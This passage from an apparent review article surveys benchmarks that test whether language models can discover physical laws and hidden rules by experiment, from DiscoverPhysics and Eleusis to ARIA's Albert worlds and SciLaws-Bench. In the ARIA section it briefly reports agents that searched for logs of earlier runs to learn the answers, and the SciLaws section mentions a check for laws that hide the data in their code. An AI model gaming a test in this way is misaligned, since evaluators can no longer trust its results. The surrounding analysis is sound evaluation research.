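Remembered physics can also hinder discovery. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both went back to textbook laws after their own measurements had ruled them out. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) reported a similar problem in Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the hardest of its imaginary worlds, the models always predicted the right direction of change, but 23 of 60 numerical predictions followed standard physics instead of the world's stated rule. Good physical judgement may also be a handicap, because in some of NewtonBench's laws the force between two bodies depends on only one of their masses,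 so the forces they exert on each other would not generally be equal and opposite. A law that is close to a familiar one can therefore be harder to find than one would expect from its formula.

A stricter test would need new laws for each round. Zheng and colleagues published all 108 of their laws, so models trained since then may have seen the answers. The test would also need some laws that don't resemble familiar ones. The simulator in *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) makes this possible because it can run worlds with arbitrary force laws.

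The test should also include some unaltered laws. Otherwise, a model that has learned to expect an alteration could do well by never proposing the standard law. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) describes a set of simulated rooms, including one control with ordinary physics and others that each change one law.

Examiners could then repeat each task with arbitrary symbols for the variables, as PhysGym does, and give the same measurements to a program that only fits power laws. If the language model did no better than that program, examiners would have little reason to credit it with more than curve-fitting.

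## Can language models find laws by choosing their own experiments?

Like the square law and the cubic, two force laws can fit the same data until someone measures in the right place. Suppose that the force on a body at distance r is either an inverse-square force, 100/r², or a screened force, which fades faster at long range:

F = 100(1 + r/10)e^(−r/10) / r²

| Distance | Inverse-square force | Screened force | Difference |
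| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 99.5 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 25.0 | 24.6 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 11.1 | 10.7 | 3.7% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 26% |
| 30 | 0.111 | 0.022 | 80% |

A few measurements at distances up to 3 will fit both laws if each has an error of about 5 per cent. A single measurement at 30 would distinguish them, provided the instrument can detect a force 900 times weaker than the inverse-square force at distance 1. If it can't, the experimenter can release a particle of mass 1 at that distance and wait. After 0.6 units of time, the particle has moved 0.02 under the first law and 0.004 under the second, which is too little to see if positions are uncertain by 0.1. After 6 units, it has moved about 2.0 or 0.4. So the experimenter has to choose both where to put the particle and when to measure its position.

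### DiscoverPhysics

The benchmark *DiscoverPhysics*, from May 2026, tests agents that choose their own experiments in 22 simulated worlds. Agents in NewtonBench also choose their measurements, but they know from the start which variables matter. In DiscoverPhysics, an agent sees only particles moving in a plane. One world has a screened force, another has a force that reverses direction at regular intervals, and a third has invisible particles. Eleven of the worlds are public and the other 11 are private.

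The agent gets up to 16 rounds. In each round, it can submit a list of test particles, specifying their starting positions and velocities and when to observe them. In some worlds it also sets their charges or masses. The simulator returns the particles' positions and velocities, with random errors in the positions. The agent can also propose a law and have a program fit its constants to the data so far. The agent is warned that the laws of physics may differ from ours, but is not told about hidden particles.

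At the end, the agent submits a short written explanation and a Python function that calculates how particles move. The function's trajectory error is its normalised mean squared error (NMSE) on new test particles. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.6, marks the explanation against a rubric that the designers wrote. To pass a world, an agent needs a trajectory error below 0.1 and an explanation score of at least 0.9 out of 1.

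The designers ran 11 models five times on every world. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Average explanation score | Trajectory error | Worlds passed on one try | Worlds passed within five tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.33 | 0.1 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.29 | 0.8 | 2.6% | 9.1% |
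| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 2.8 | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 6.7 | 0.9% | 4.5% |

Four of the other models never passed a world. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 11 of the 22 worlds at least once, but a scientist with five different proposals would still have to work out which was right. GPT-5.5 made more accurate predictions than Claude Opus 4.7 but passed fewer worlds. The judge comes from the same company as Claude Opus 4.7, which could have biased the judging in that model's favour, though the judge gave GPT-5.5 higher explanation scores when both models had only two, four or eight rounds.

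Both leading models ran at their default reasoning effort (high for Claude Opus 4.7, medium for GPT-5.5) and have since been replaced by stronger ones. Their scores are best read as a minimum for what language models can do on this test.

### Chosen and random experiments

To measure how much the choice of experiments mattered, the designers repeated the test with random starting positions for the particles. The agents still saw the results and proposed laws. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better with experiments they had chosen themselves. The open-weight models did about equally well either way, so they probably gained little from choosing.

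The two leading models also used extra rounds differently. Claude Opus 4.7 kept improving up to 16 rounds. GPT-5.5 was ahead at first, but its explanations and pass rate stopped improving after about four rounds. Its predictions kept getting more accurate, and the designers suspect that GPT-5.5 settled on a law early and then only refined the constants.

Two of Claude Opus 4.7's runs in the same world show how much the choice of observation time can matter. The force there was proportional to cos(πt/2), so it turned from attraction to repulsion and back every four units of time. In the first run, the agent noticed that the particles' velocities were oscillating, observed them for much longer, and found the law. In the second, it guessed early on that the force was a constant times 1/r and then tested this at shorter and shorter times. At t = 0.1 the force still has 98.8 per cent of its initial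 strength, so these experiments could not show that the guess was wrong. The agent submitted the wrong law after five of its 16 rounds.

For the public worlds, the designers also had Claude Opus 4.7 read each failed run with too large a trajectory error and assign it a main cause. It attributed 8 of its own 30 failures, but only 1 of GPT-5.5's 20, mainly to not designing experiments that could separate rival hypotheses. GPT-5.5 more often failed to consider the right kind of law (9 cases) or wrote code that broke down when particles came very close together (8 cases), though in some of those 8 it had found the right law.

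### Hidden particles and extra dimensions

Both models did worst where the law depended on something they could not observe. In the dark matter world, 20 visible particles and 10 invisible ones pull on the agent's five probes. Neither model proposed invisible particles in any run. GPT-5.5 proposed a force pulling everything towards the centre, and Claude Opus 4.7 proposed a stronger pull from the visible particles. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration 6.7 times larger than the visible particles could produce, and attributed this to noise and chaotic motion.

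In another world, the particles move in a plane but the force also spreads into a third dimension, which is curled up too small to see. Close to the source, the force falls as 1/r², and far away it falls as 1/r. An agent that looks at only one of these ranges will find a simple law that fits only that range.

The designers attribute most failures to insufficient experimentation. In *LLM-IDEA*, Shetty and Braga-Neto (2026) checked this for the public worlds by calculating what the allowed experiments could reveal. For the extra dimension, they agree that the choice of experiment was crucial, since only 5 of the 65 experiments they tried could determine its size accurately enough. But in the dark matter world, even the benchmark's default experiment provided enough information to tell hidden particles from a stronger pull from the visible ones, so the agents mainly failed to interpret their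 data.

Shetty and Braga-Neto also found that in two of the benchmark's 11 public worlds, the rubric gives top marks for saying that the force comes from a "fractional operator" and lower marks for calling it a power law. The two descriptions give exactly the same force at every distance, so no experiment can distinguish them. In all 15 cases where a model's predictions were accurate in these worlds, its average explanation score was below the pass mark. The same was true in 5 of the 9 cases with accurate predictions in worlds without this kind of problem. The published pass rates therefore probably understate how often agents found the law.

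### Newer scores

Later studies have raised the scores considerably by changing how agents keep track of their hypotheses. *EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the agent maintain several rival models of the world. The agent looks for the experiment on which the models' predictions differ most, and records each prediction before running it. It then revises the models whose predictions were wrong, and may add a hidden variable to them, but rejects any revision that conflicts with earlier results.

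With this method, GPT-5.5 passed 56.4 per cent of worlds on one try and 63.6 per cent within five. An ordinary agent with the same model passed 7.3 and 27.3 per cent. These percentages are consistent with a test on the 11 public worlds (63.6 per cent would be seven of them), so they are not directly comparable with the original results on all 22. The method changes both how the agent revises its hypotheses and how it chooses experiments, and the scores do not show how much each change contributed.

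Yu and colleagues, whose agents record evidence for and against each hypothesis, report a smaller gain on the public worlds. Gemini-3.7-Flash rose from 6.1 to 15.2 per cent on one try and from 18.2 to 36.4 per cent within three. Its trajectory error fell to a tenth of its previous level, but its average explanation score also fell slightly, from 0.54 to 0.51.

Newer models also need experiments when they already know the laws. In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra puzzles in ordinary mechanics, such as setting up a catapult to hit a target. It almost never solved the two hardest kinds on the first attempt. Its success rates rose to 100 and 76 per cent when it could experiment and had a written list of lessons from earlier trials. These puzzles test whether a model can apply known physics precisely. That is easier to check than a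 new law, but it requires some of the same skill in choosing trials.

### Getting by with fewer measurements

Real experiments cost money and telescope time is scarce, so a good choice of observations should also reduce the number needed. Gravity-Bench, which Koblischke, Jang and colleagues introduced in 2025, limits how many observations an agent can make of two bodies moving under gravity. Planning matters even in such a simple system. On a very elongated orbit (eccentricity 0.9), for example, a body spends only about 7 per cent of its time within half its average orbital distance, where the force is strongest. Ten evenly spaced observations could miss that part of the orbit completely. But *DiscoverPhysics* notes that with two bodies it is evident which quantities matter, so this problem is narrower than the ones in that paper.

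Mandve and Fernando set out to reduce the number of measurements on NewtonBench. Their method, "explore, then commit", gives part of the work to an ordinary program:

1. The program varies one input at a time and fits a power law to the results.
2. The language model sees these results and proposes up to five laws.
3. The program calculates what each law predicts at 2,048 possible inputs and measures up to four where the predictions differ most. The model can then revise its proposals, for up to eight turns in all.
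4. A fresh prompt gives the model the measurements and any draft law, without the earlier discussion, and asks for a final answer. It cannot request more measurements.

The last step is meant to keep the model from sticking with its first idea. The table compares this method with an ordinary agent on laws of medium difficulty. It averages the results of three versions of the method, one of which chose its measurements at random in step 3.

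| Model | Measurements, ordinary agent | Measurements, new method | Laws found, ordinary agent | Laws found, new method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 44.0 | 8.8 | 8.3% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini with code | 22.5 | 8.6 | 16.7% | 40.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.2 | 10.9 | 16.7% | 29.2% |
| GPT-4.1 with code | 43.0 | 8.9 | 37.5% | 43.1% |

The new method used far fewer measurements, but this is partly due to the rules. After the first step, it could take at most four measurements at a time, while the ordinary agent could request any number.

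Choosing measurements by disagreement also made little difference to the number of laws found. GPT-4.1 with code found 11 of 24 laws when the program picked measurements at random, and 10 with each of two ways of measuring disagreement. The gains therefore seem to come mostly from the other steps, such as the systematic first measurements and the power-law fit. Choosing by disagreement did lead to somewhat more accurate predictions.

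Shetty and Braga-Neto found a clearer disadvantage for random choice in a different task. They took 62 systems whose equations were known except for the constants, added 1 per cent noise, and compared several rules for choosing one further experiment. The typical error in the constants was about 0.9 per cent with random choice. It fell to 0.28 per cent when they chose the experiment on which differently fitted versions of the equation disagreed most, and to 0.16 per cent with a standard statistical rule that minimises the expected error. The choice of experiment matters more when measurements are noisy. NewtonBench's measurements in Mandve and Fernando's test were exact, so almost any few measurements were enough once the model had the right form.

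For one of the 62 systems, an electrical circuit, no choice helped. Its equation was

dx/dt = (c₀ − x/c₁) / c₂

If c₀ and c₂ are doubled and c₁ is halved, every prediction stays the same, so an agent could measure x forever without learning the three constants. Shetty and Braga-Neto's program detects such cases in advance, so the agent can stop or look for a different kind of experiment.

### Do agents use what they find?

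A well-chosen experiment is useful only if the agent revises its hypothesis when the result contradicts it. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents do this in 626 traces (records of an agent's reasoning and actions). The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B, all now old models. Their tasks came from eight areas, including identifying unknown ions in a solution, working out a hidden circuit and running molecular simulations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each hypothesis, test and result in the traces and the links between them. Human experts who checked 25 traces agreed with 95.7 per cent of its labels.

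The study reports that agents ignored evidence in 68 per cent of traces and revised their beliefs after a refutation in 26 per cent. A trace counts towards the 68 per cent if the agent failed to use even one of the results it collected. Longer traces contain more results to ignore, which may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the three models, had the highest rate (81 per cent) and GPT-OSS-120B the lowest (35 per cent). The rate was also higher in routine tasks (82 per cent) than in tasks that required testing hypotheses (60 per cent).

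The 26 per cent is a share of all traces, including those in which nothing contradicted the agent's hypothesis. It does not mean that agents ignored three refutations out of four. A separate count covers traces in which the agent left a contradiction unresolved:

| Model | Revised a belief after refutation | Left a contradiction unresolved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 24% |
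| GPT-OSS-120B | 13% | 8% |

The same trace can appear in both columns. Even so, unresolved contradictions were common, and in 53 per cent of traces an agent stated a hypothesis it never tested.

Ríos-García and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they argue that better instructions and tools around a model cannot repair these habits, and that developers will have to train models to reason differently. In their data, differences in the models' reasoning ability explained far more of the variation in success than the choice between two ways of running the agent, but neither way required the agent to keep a record of its hypotheses. *EvoSCM* requires one, and it raised GPT-5.5's pass rate on one try almost eightfold without retraining. Yu and colleagues also found on NewtonBench that keeping such a record reduced, from 15.7 to 9.5 per cent, the share of traces in which the agent recognised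 conflicting evidence but kept its belief.

Without such a requirement, agents may not keep track of their beliefs at all. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes an agent that planned its own work and cycled through hypotheses, tests and results without ever stating a belief and updating it. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), agents analysed biological data from which the researchers had removed the evidence for the expected answer. The agents often noticed that it was missing, but those using Claude still earned 77 per cent of the credit for giving that answer. When the researchers reversed the evidence, the agents' answers often did not change.

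### Exploring without a task

All of these agents knew that they were supposed to find or explain something. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* told 12 models only to explore simulated rooms containing balls and boxes. In 14 of the rooms, one physical law had been altered. A discovery counted only if the model stated the law correctly and supported it with its own experiments. GPT-6 Astra did so in 16.7 per cent of runs, and the other 11 models never did. The judge, GPT-6.1-Sol, is also an OpenAI model, so it may have been biased towards GPT-6 Astra.

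GPT-6 Astra used one of its experiments to separate two rules that fit the same data. A red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided, and changed back when they collided again. Either the balls were swapping colours, or each was flipping to the other colour on its own. GPT-6 Astra then made two red balls collide. Both would stay red if they swapped colours and turn blue if they flipped, and they stayed red.

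Claude Opus 5 also named the correct law in 16.7 per cent of runs, but none of its reports passed the check on evidence. GPT-6 Astra's experiments supported its report in 97.6 per cent of runs, but it usually stopped before finding the whole law. In one room, for instance, it reported that red balls attracted each other but did not establish how the force depended on distance. When the researchers told it to look for an altered law and gave it a clue, its discovery rate rose to 28.6 per cent. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 did not help, because the model still stopped after about 40.

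## Can language models find rules that are not equations?

The rule GPT-6 Astra found for the coloured balls, that they swap colours when they collide, is not an equation, and neither is the rule that nitrates dissolve. Rules in words are harder to score than equations because a computer algebra program can check whether two formulas are equivalent, but not whether two sentences are. The same rule can be phrased in many ways. In a card game, for example, "colours must alternate" and "red follows black and black follows red" allow exactly the same cards. An answer can also be partly right, for example if it names the right cause but the wrong conditions. And a rule can be true but too narrow. "Sodium nitrate and potassium nitrate dissolve" has no exceptions, but it misses the general rule that nitrates dissolve.

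### The 2-4-6 task

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason showed how easily people settle on a rule that is too narrow (described in Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, *Failing to Falsify*, 2026). He told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other sets of three numbers. After each proposal, he told them only whether it fitted.

Suppose someone guesses "even numbers rising by two" and tries 8-10-12 and then 20-22-24. Both get a yes, as would any other triple that fits the guess, because the hidden rule is three numbers in increasing order. Trying 1-2-3 would refute the guess, since it gets a yes without fitting it. The agents in the trace study described earlier often ignored their results, but a person who tests only triples that fit the guess can take account of every result and still be wrong.

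Six of the participants were right the first time they announced a rule, and 21 eventually found the rule. The six had proposed about 1.8 sets that contradicted their guess for every set that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

Testing cases that fit a guess is not always a mistake, as Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987. It depends on how the guess relates to the true rule. Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, list the possible relations. If the guess fits 2-4-6 but is wrong, there are three possibilities:

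| The guess is | Guess | True rule | Test that refutes the guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Too narrow | Even numbers rising by two | Increasing numbers | 1-2-3 (doesn't fit the guess, gets a yes) |
| Too broad | Increasing numbers | Even numbers rising by two | 1-2-3 (fits the guess, gets a no) |
| Partly right | Three even numbers | Increasing numbers | 6-4-2 (fits the guess, gets a no) or 1-2-3 (doesn't fit, gets a yes) |

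Someone looking for the rule does not know which row applies, so it makes sense to try both kinds of test.

### How language models do on it

Jhaveri and colleagues gave language models a harder version of Wason's task, with new rules. Each starting set fitted four rules, any of which could be the hidden one. For instance, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3". The models had 45 turns. Success ranged from 6 per cent for Qwen3-8B, a small model, without step-by-step reasoning to 73 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's rate is about the same as that of Wason's participants who eventually succeeded, although the rules were different.

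The researchers also tried two instructions that psychologists developed for people. "Think in opposites" tells the model to pick a property of its last test and try the opposite. "Dual goal" asks for two rules, one for the sets that fit and one for those that don't. The table shows average success rates, calculated from the published scores. Three Qwen models appear in both rows because they were tested both with and without reasoning.

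| Models | Ordinary instructions | Think in opposites | Dual goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The instructions helped the reasoning models considerably, and most of them also began to propose more tests that contradicted their guesses. This is fairly good evidence that the choice of tests was part of the problem. It can't be the whole problem, though, because Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 33 to 41 per cent with reasoning switched on, even though it tested fewer cases that contradicted its guess.

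The original 2-4-6 puzzle is probably in the models' training data, so Bertolazzi and colleagues replaced the numbers with words. A model might be given "pocketed bat, skimmer, tarsius glis" and have to find the rule "animals". The examples always came from a narrower category, in this case vertebrates, so a model's first guess was usually too narrow. Of 12 models, GPT-5.2-Chat did best, finding the rule in 75 of 100 games. The best model without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, found it in 41.

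Only 27 per cent of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests fitted its current guess, compared with 66 to 82 per cent for the models without reasoning. Across all 12 models, those that mostly tested cases fitting their guess did worse. We should expect this, since such tests cannot refute a guess that is too narrow. The models also failed by proposing rules about spelling instead of meaning. In 92 per cent of the games it lost, GPT-5.2-Chat had at some point proposed such a rule, for example that all the words start with the same letter.

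### Zendo and Eleusis

In the game Zendo, players build arrangements of coloured blocks to find out which ones satisfy a hidden rule. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) adapted the game for language models by describing the blocks in text. *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) uses images instead, with 28 hidden rules such as "an odd number of pieces" or "a pyramid touching an upright piece". The agent starts with one arrangement that fits the rule and one that doesn't. It then proposes new arrangements and predicts whether each will fit. After a correct prediction, it can guess the rule, and if the guess is wrong, it is given a counterexample. The game ends after about 30 examples.

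The best agents built on language models won 36 per cent of games. Given text descriptions instead of images, the best won 59 per cent, so they had trouble both seeing the blocks and finding the rule. Nineteen people played six of the games and won 73 per cent. The two OpenAI models in the test ran at low reasoning effort, so higher effort might narrow the gap.

As with equations, predicting well did not always mean finding the rule. One agent predicted 81 per cent of labels correctly but won only 16 per cent of its games. The human players predicted only 54 per cent correctly. Some of them may have been trying arrangements they were unsure about, which would have helped them learn but lowered their prediction scores.

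The study also estimated that random arrangements reduced uncertainty about the rule by 0.39 bits on average, while those proposed by the language-model agents reduced it by 0.25 bits or less, partly because the agents often repeated themselves. A conventional search program given the game's full vocabulary of rules won 92 per cent of games, but it always failed on a rule that its vocabulary could not express. A symbolic regression program that lacks division has the same limitation.

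Language models have done much better at Eleusis, a card game in which players work out which cards a secret rule allows. *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?* (Louapre, 2026), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, turned the game into a single-player test with 26 rules, each played three times. On each turn, the model plays a card, learns whether the rule allows it, and may guess the rule. GPT-5.2 Pro found the rule in 97 per cent of rounds and GPT-5.2 in 95 per cent. Most of the rules were simple, such as "only red cards" or "each card must have a different suit from the last", and the study had no human baseline.

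Neither model had the highest score, because the scoring rewarded speed. Models lost one point for each extra turn and two for each wrong guess. GPT-5.2 Pro waited 4.6 turns on average after it had the right rule. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 17.3 points out of a theoretical maximum of 30. Most models instead guessed too soon. When they reported 80 per cent confidence, they were often right only about 20 per cent of the time.

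Louapre dealt with the problem of phrasing by having a language model translate each guess into code. A program then played 100 random continuations of the game and checked whether the guess and the true rule allowed the same cards. This is also a sensible way to decide when a narrow rule should count as correct. If the true rule is "same colour as the previous card" and the first card is red, only red cards can follow. A model that guesses "only red cards" gets full credit, since no further play could prove it wrong.

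Some guesses were too narrow, and playing another card could have shown this. In one game, the rule was that ranks repeat in pairs, and the accepted cards were 6♠ 6♦ 9♠ 9♦ 7♠ 7♦ 9♠. Claude Haiku 4.5 noticed the pairs but added that spades and diamonds had to alternate, which happened to be true so far. Playing the nine of hearts next would have refuted the extra condition, because the game would have accepted the card.

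However, recent models did better than the human participants in Wu, Zhang and Zhang's *BBQ-Bench*, where a model has to identify a hidden function by choosing inputs and seeing the outputs. The results from games therefore depend a lot on the kind of rule and on whether the model has to read images.

### Rules from biology and chemistry

*On LLM-Based Scientific Inductive Reasoning Beyond Equations* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced SIRBench-V1, a benchmark with more connection to science than tasks about blocks and cards. It has seven tasks, in which a model normally sees five examples. Three involve DNA: translating it into the amino acids that make up proteins, writing out the table that governs the translation, and working out an operation such as reversing the sequence. The other four involve molecules: designing one from a description, describing a given one, predicting the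 product of a reaction, and converting between chemical names and notations.

Lin and colleagues compared four ways of prompting three models. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average score, 43.8 per cent, when it answered directly. Its average fell to 38.7 per cent when it had to state a rule and then apply it. Proposing five rules and voting on their answers gave 42.0 per cent, and revising the best of several rules gave 39.1 per cent. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku did not exceed 34 per cent with any method.

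These averages are hard to interpret because they combine exact accuracy with a measure of molecular similarity and an LLM judge's marks, and because the chemistry tasks had as few as 30 questions each. A model can also answer many of the chemistry questions using what it learned in training. Naming a molecule, for instance, depends much more on having already learned the naming conventions than on inferring them from five examples.

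The DNA tasks give a clearer result, because Lin and colleagues could alter the rule. Cells read DNA in groups of three letters, called codons, and most codons stand for a particular amino acid. The researchers shuffled these assignments, leaving only the start and stop signals unchanged. NewtonBench's counterfactual laws use the same idea. The table shows how accurately each model recovered the codon assignments from examples.

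| Model | Real table | Shuffled table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.5% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.8% | 12.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.1% | 32.1% |

Most of the success with the real table therefore came from recall. The shuffled table is not conceptually difficult, since each codon lines up with one amino acid, but the model has to keep its place in sequences hundreds of letters long. All three models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. Still, the gap between the real and shuffled tables is a good reason to distrust any biology test that uses only real rules.

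### Hypotheses from tables of data

*DiscoveryBench* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), asks for hypotheses about data. It has 264 tasks with real data, based on published research in six fields, including sociology, biology and economics, and another 903 with synthetic data. Each task supplies one or more tables and a question, such as how socioeconomic status affects college degree completion for women compared with men. The expected answer is that the effect is larger for women (0.4995) than for men (0.4467).

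To give partial credit, the benchmark divides a hypothesis into a context (where it holds), variables and a relationship. An LLM judge compares each part with the expected answer:

score = context match × average of (variable match × relationship match)

The average covers the parts of the hypothesis whose contexts match. The context and variable scores fall if the answer leaves something out or adds something. The relationship gets 100 if it is exactly right, 50 if it is broader than the expected one but includes it, and 0 otherwise, even if it is true but too narrow. An answer that the effect merely differs between women and men should therefore get 50 for the relationship.

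The best system scored 24.5, but it could see its score after each attempt and try again up to three times. Without this feedback, the best score was 16.3. Llama 3 scored 11.5 without seeing any data, and between 11.5 and 13.5 with the data but no feedback. *GenoMAS* (2025) partly explains how a model can score without data. Many of the questions name the variables, and some also give the direction of the relationship, so a model can score well by repeating the question. *GenoMAS* also found that its judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave the expected answers only 85 out of 100 when it compared them with themselves.

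Progress since then seems to have been slow. *Agentics 2.0* (2026) cites 33.7 as the best DiscoveryBench score in AstaBench, a larger collection of tests. In Ai2's *AstaBench update* (April 2026), GPT-5.5 led the data-analysis category, which includes DiscoveryBench, but top scores in that category had improved only moderately since August 2025. Because the judge is so unreliable, it is hard to know how much of the remaining gap is due to the models.

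Two benchmarks from October 2026 test what a hypothesis implies instead of comparing sentences. OpenHypBench, introduced in *Searching for What Matters* (2026), gives the system a table with at least a million rows and 53 to 65 variables and names an outcome, but asks no question. The data come from simulations modelled on real tables, with 351 planted hypotheses across 15 tables. One hypothesis might be that customers are six percentage points more likely to leave once 47 days have passed since their last purchase. The examiner changes the time since last purchase in the simulation and checks whether the outcome changes as claimed, so a correct hypothesis gets credit for accuracy even if nobody planted it. The best system found 51 per cent of the planted hypotheses, and 47 per cent of its proposals were correct. In most failures, it had identified a relevant variable but got the form of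 the effect or its conditions wrong.

*From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (Xie, Long and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechHypoBench, a benchmark in which a language model must explain how something happens. Its 300 tasks combine mechanisms from published papers with conditions from unrelated real data sets, and neutral labels make the original papers harder to recognise. A separate language model reads only the proposed explanation and predicts whether a result will rise, fall or stay the same when one condition changes. The score is the percentage of correct predictions.

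| Explanation given to the separate model | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True mechanism, with equations | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| True mechanism, in words | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| Best agent's explanation (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 64.9% | 50.8% |
| Explanation from a different task | 38.1% | 39.9% |

The second row is the fairest target for an agent that answers in words, because even a correct description leaves some details open. The agents scored well below it, although their scores include some tasks for which they produced no valid answer. Giving them summaries of how the result varied with each condition raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, so they had missed patterns that were already in the data. Keeping structured records of their findings added only about 2 points. Such records helped much more in the simulated worlds of the previous section, where agents could run new experiments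 when they found a contradiction.

### ARIA's Albert benchmark

ARIA, a British research funding agency, tested whether agents could find several rules at once by experiment. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), published in June, describes five virtual worlds for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each has about five hidden rules that do not hold on Earth, and between three and six simulated instruments. As in DiscoverPhysics, the agent has to decide which experiments to run. ARIA's agent, Albert, divides the work among five roles, all played by language models:

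1. The Explorer uses the instruments to make some first observations.
2. The Theorist reads the results so far and proposes several hypotheses, some riskier than others, with experiments to test them.
3. The Director chooses which hypothesis to test next, or submits a final theory.
4. The Technician carries out the chosen experiment and does not change the plan.
5. The Chronicler condenses old records when they become too long for the model to read.

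The Explorer works only once. The other roles repeat for up to 24 hours, after which the Director has to submit the best theory so far. Gemini and GPT models then read the theory and vote on how many of the hidden rules it contains, with no credit for partly correct rules. Each model gets three runs per world, and only the best counts. ARIA adds up the results for the five worlds and scales the total to between 0 and 1.

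| World | Rules found by GPT-5.5 | Rules found by Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemistry | All 5 | 2 |
| Causal relationships | All but one | All |
| Ecology, genetics and physics | No more than 3 of 5 in each | No more than 3 of 5 in each |

If every world had exactly five rules, GPT-5.5 could have found at most 18 of the 25 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at most 16. In ecology, genetics and physics, there were rules that no model found. Still, ARIA reports a large improvement over the previous six months, and finding all five chemistry rules is impressive because that world does not follow ordinary chemistry.

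The scoring is generous, however. It counts the best of three runs, so a model that finds every rule in a third of its runs would still have about a 70 per cent chance of full marks. It also does not penalise wrong rules, so a theory with five correct rules and twenty false ones would get the same score as a theory with only the five, even though a scientist would have to test all twenty-five.

In early runs, some agents also looked for the logs of previous attempts, from which they could have learned the rules. ARIA now isolates the runs from one another and restricts what the agents can remember. It keeps the details of the worlds secret to keep them out of training data. This secrecy is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the rules resemble familiar ones, or whether the instruments could have revealed the rules that every model missed.

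## Can language models improve on published laws in real data?

The hidden rules of ARIA's worlds are known, but nobody has a certified true law for real measurements to compare an answer with. An examiner can instead test whether a proposed law fits new observations better than published formulas do. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with SciLaws-Bench, a benchmark from September 2026. It has 118 problems from six disciplines, on subjects such as the bending of light in crystals and the efficiency of chillers. The problems draw on 381 papers, 291 candidate laws and about 8 million data points.

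### From papers to problems

The designers used language models to search for papers with linked data sets, and people checked the important decisions. Each problem needed public data, an established closed-form law, and enough guidance in the literature on how a sensible law should behave. At least one published formula also had to predict better than a naive baseline. The designers favoured active research topics where the published laws seemed to leave room for improvement. They then turned the formulas into code, held out some of the data, and used the papers to write a rubric for each problem.

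In 52 of the problems, the data come from several groups, such as different crystals. The law must have the same form in every group, but a few constants can differ, just as Boyle's k depends on how much air is in the tube. In the crystal problem, the agent works with measurements of 11 materials. For each of three new materials, the examiner then fits the law's constants to part of the data and scores the law's predictions for the rest.

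Each problem has two versions. In SciLaws-Real, the agent gets a fixed table of real data and proposes a law, and no single answer counts as correct. In SciLaws-Parallel, the agent starts with no data and can run up to ten rounds of experiments on a simulator that follows a hidden law.

The hidden law is a published formula with a change to its structure. For example, a formula for how strongly the ground shakes in an earthquake might gain a term for the energy that rock absorbs as the waves pass through it. Several agents proposed changes, and a judge picked one that was simple and physically plausible. The designers fitted the new law's constants to the real data. They also took the simulator's random errors from the real data, and scaled them down where they would have obscured the law. These laws are similar to NewtonBench's counterfactual laws, but they have to satisfy the known constraints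 of each problem.

### Three scores

The first score, for fit, applies to the real data. Where a lower error is better, it is

fit = 1 − ½ × (error of the proposed law ÷ error of the best published formula)

and anything below 0 counts as 0. The best published formula therefore gets 0.5 and a perfect predictor gets 1. A law with twice the published formula's error gets 0, and one with a fifth less error gets 0.6. Problems that use R² have a similar scale.

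The validity score is the share of rubric items that the law satisfies. A rubric might require that a quantity never be negative, that it rise with temperature, or that the law contain a particular term. A law gets 0 for validity if it fails a separate check for cheating, such as hiding a table of the data in its code.

The third score, for structure, applies only to the simulator. A law gets 0.25 for the right variables or general trend, 0.5 for the published formula, 0.75 for that formula plus most of the added terms, and 1 for the complete hidden law.

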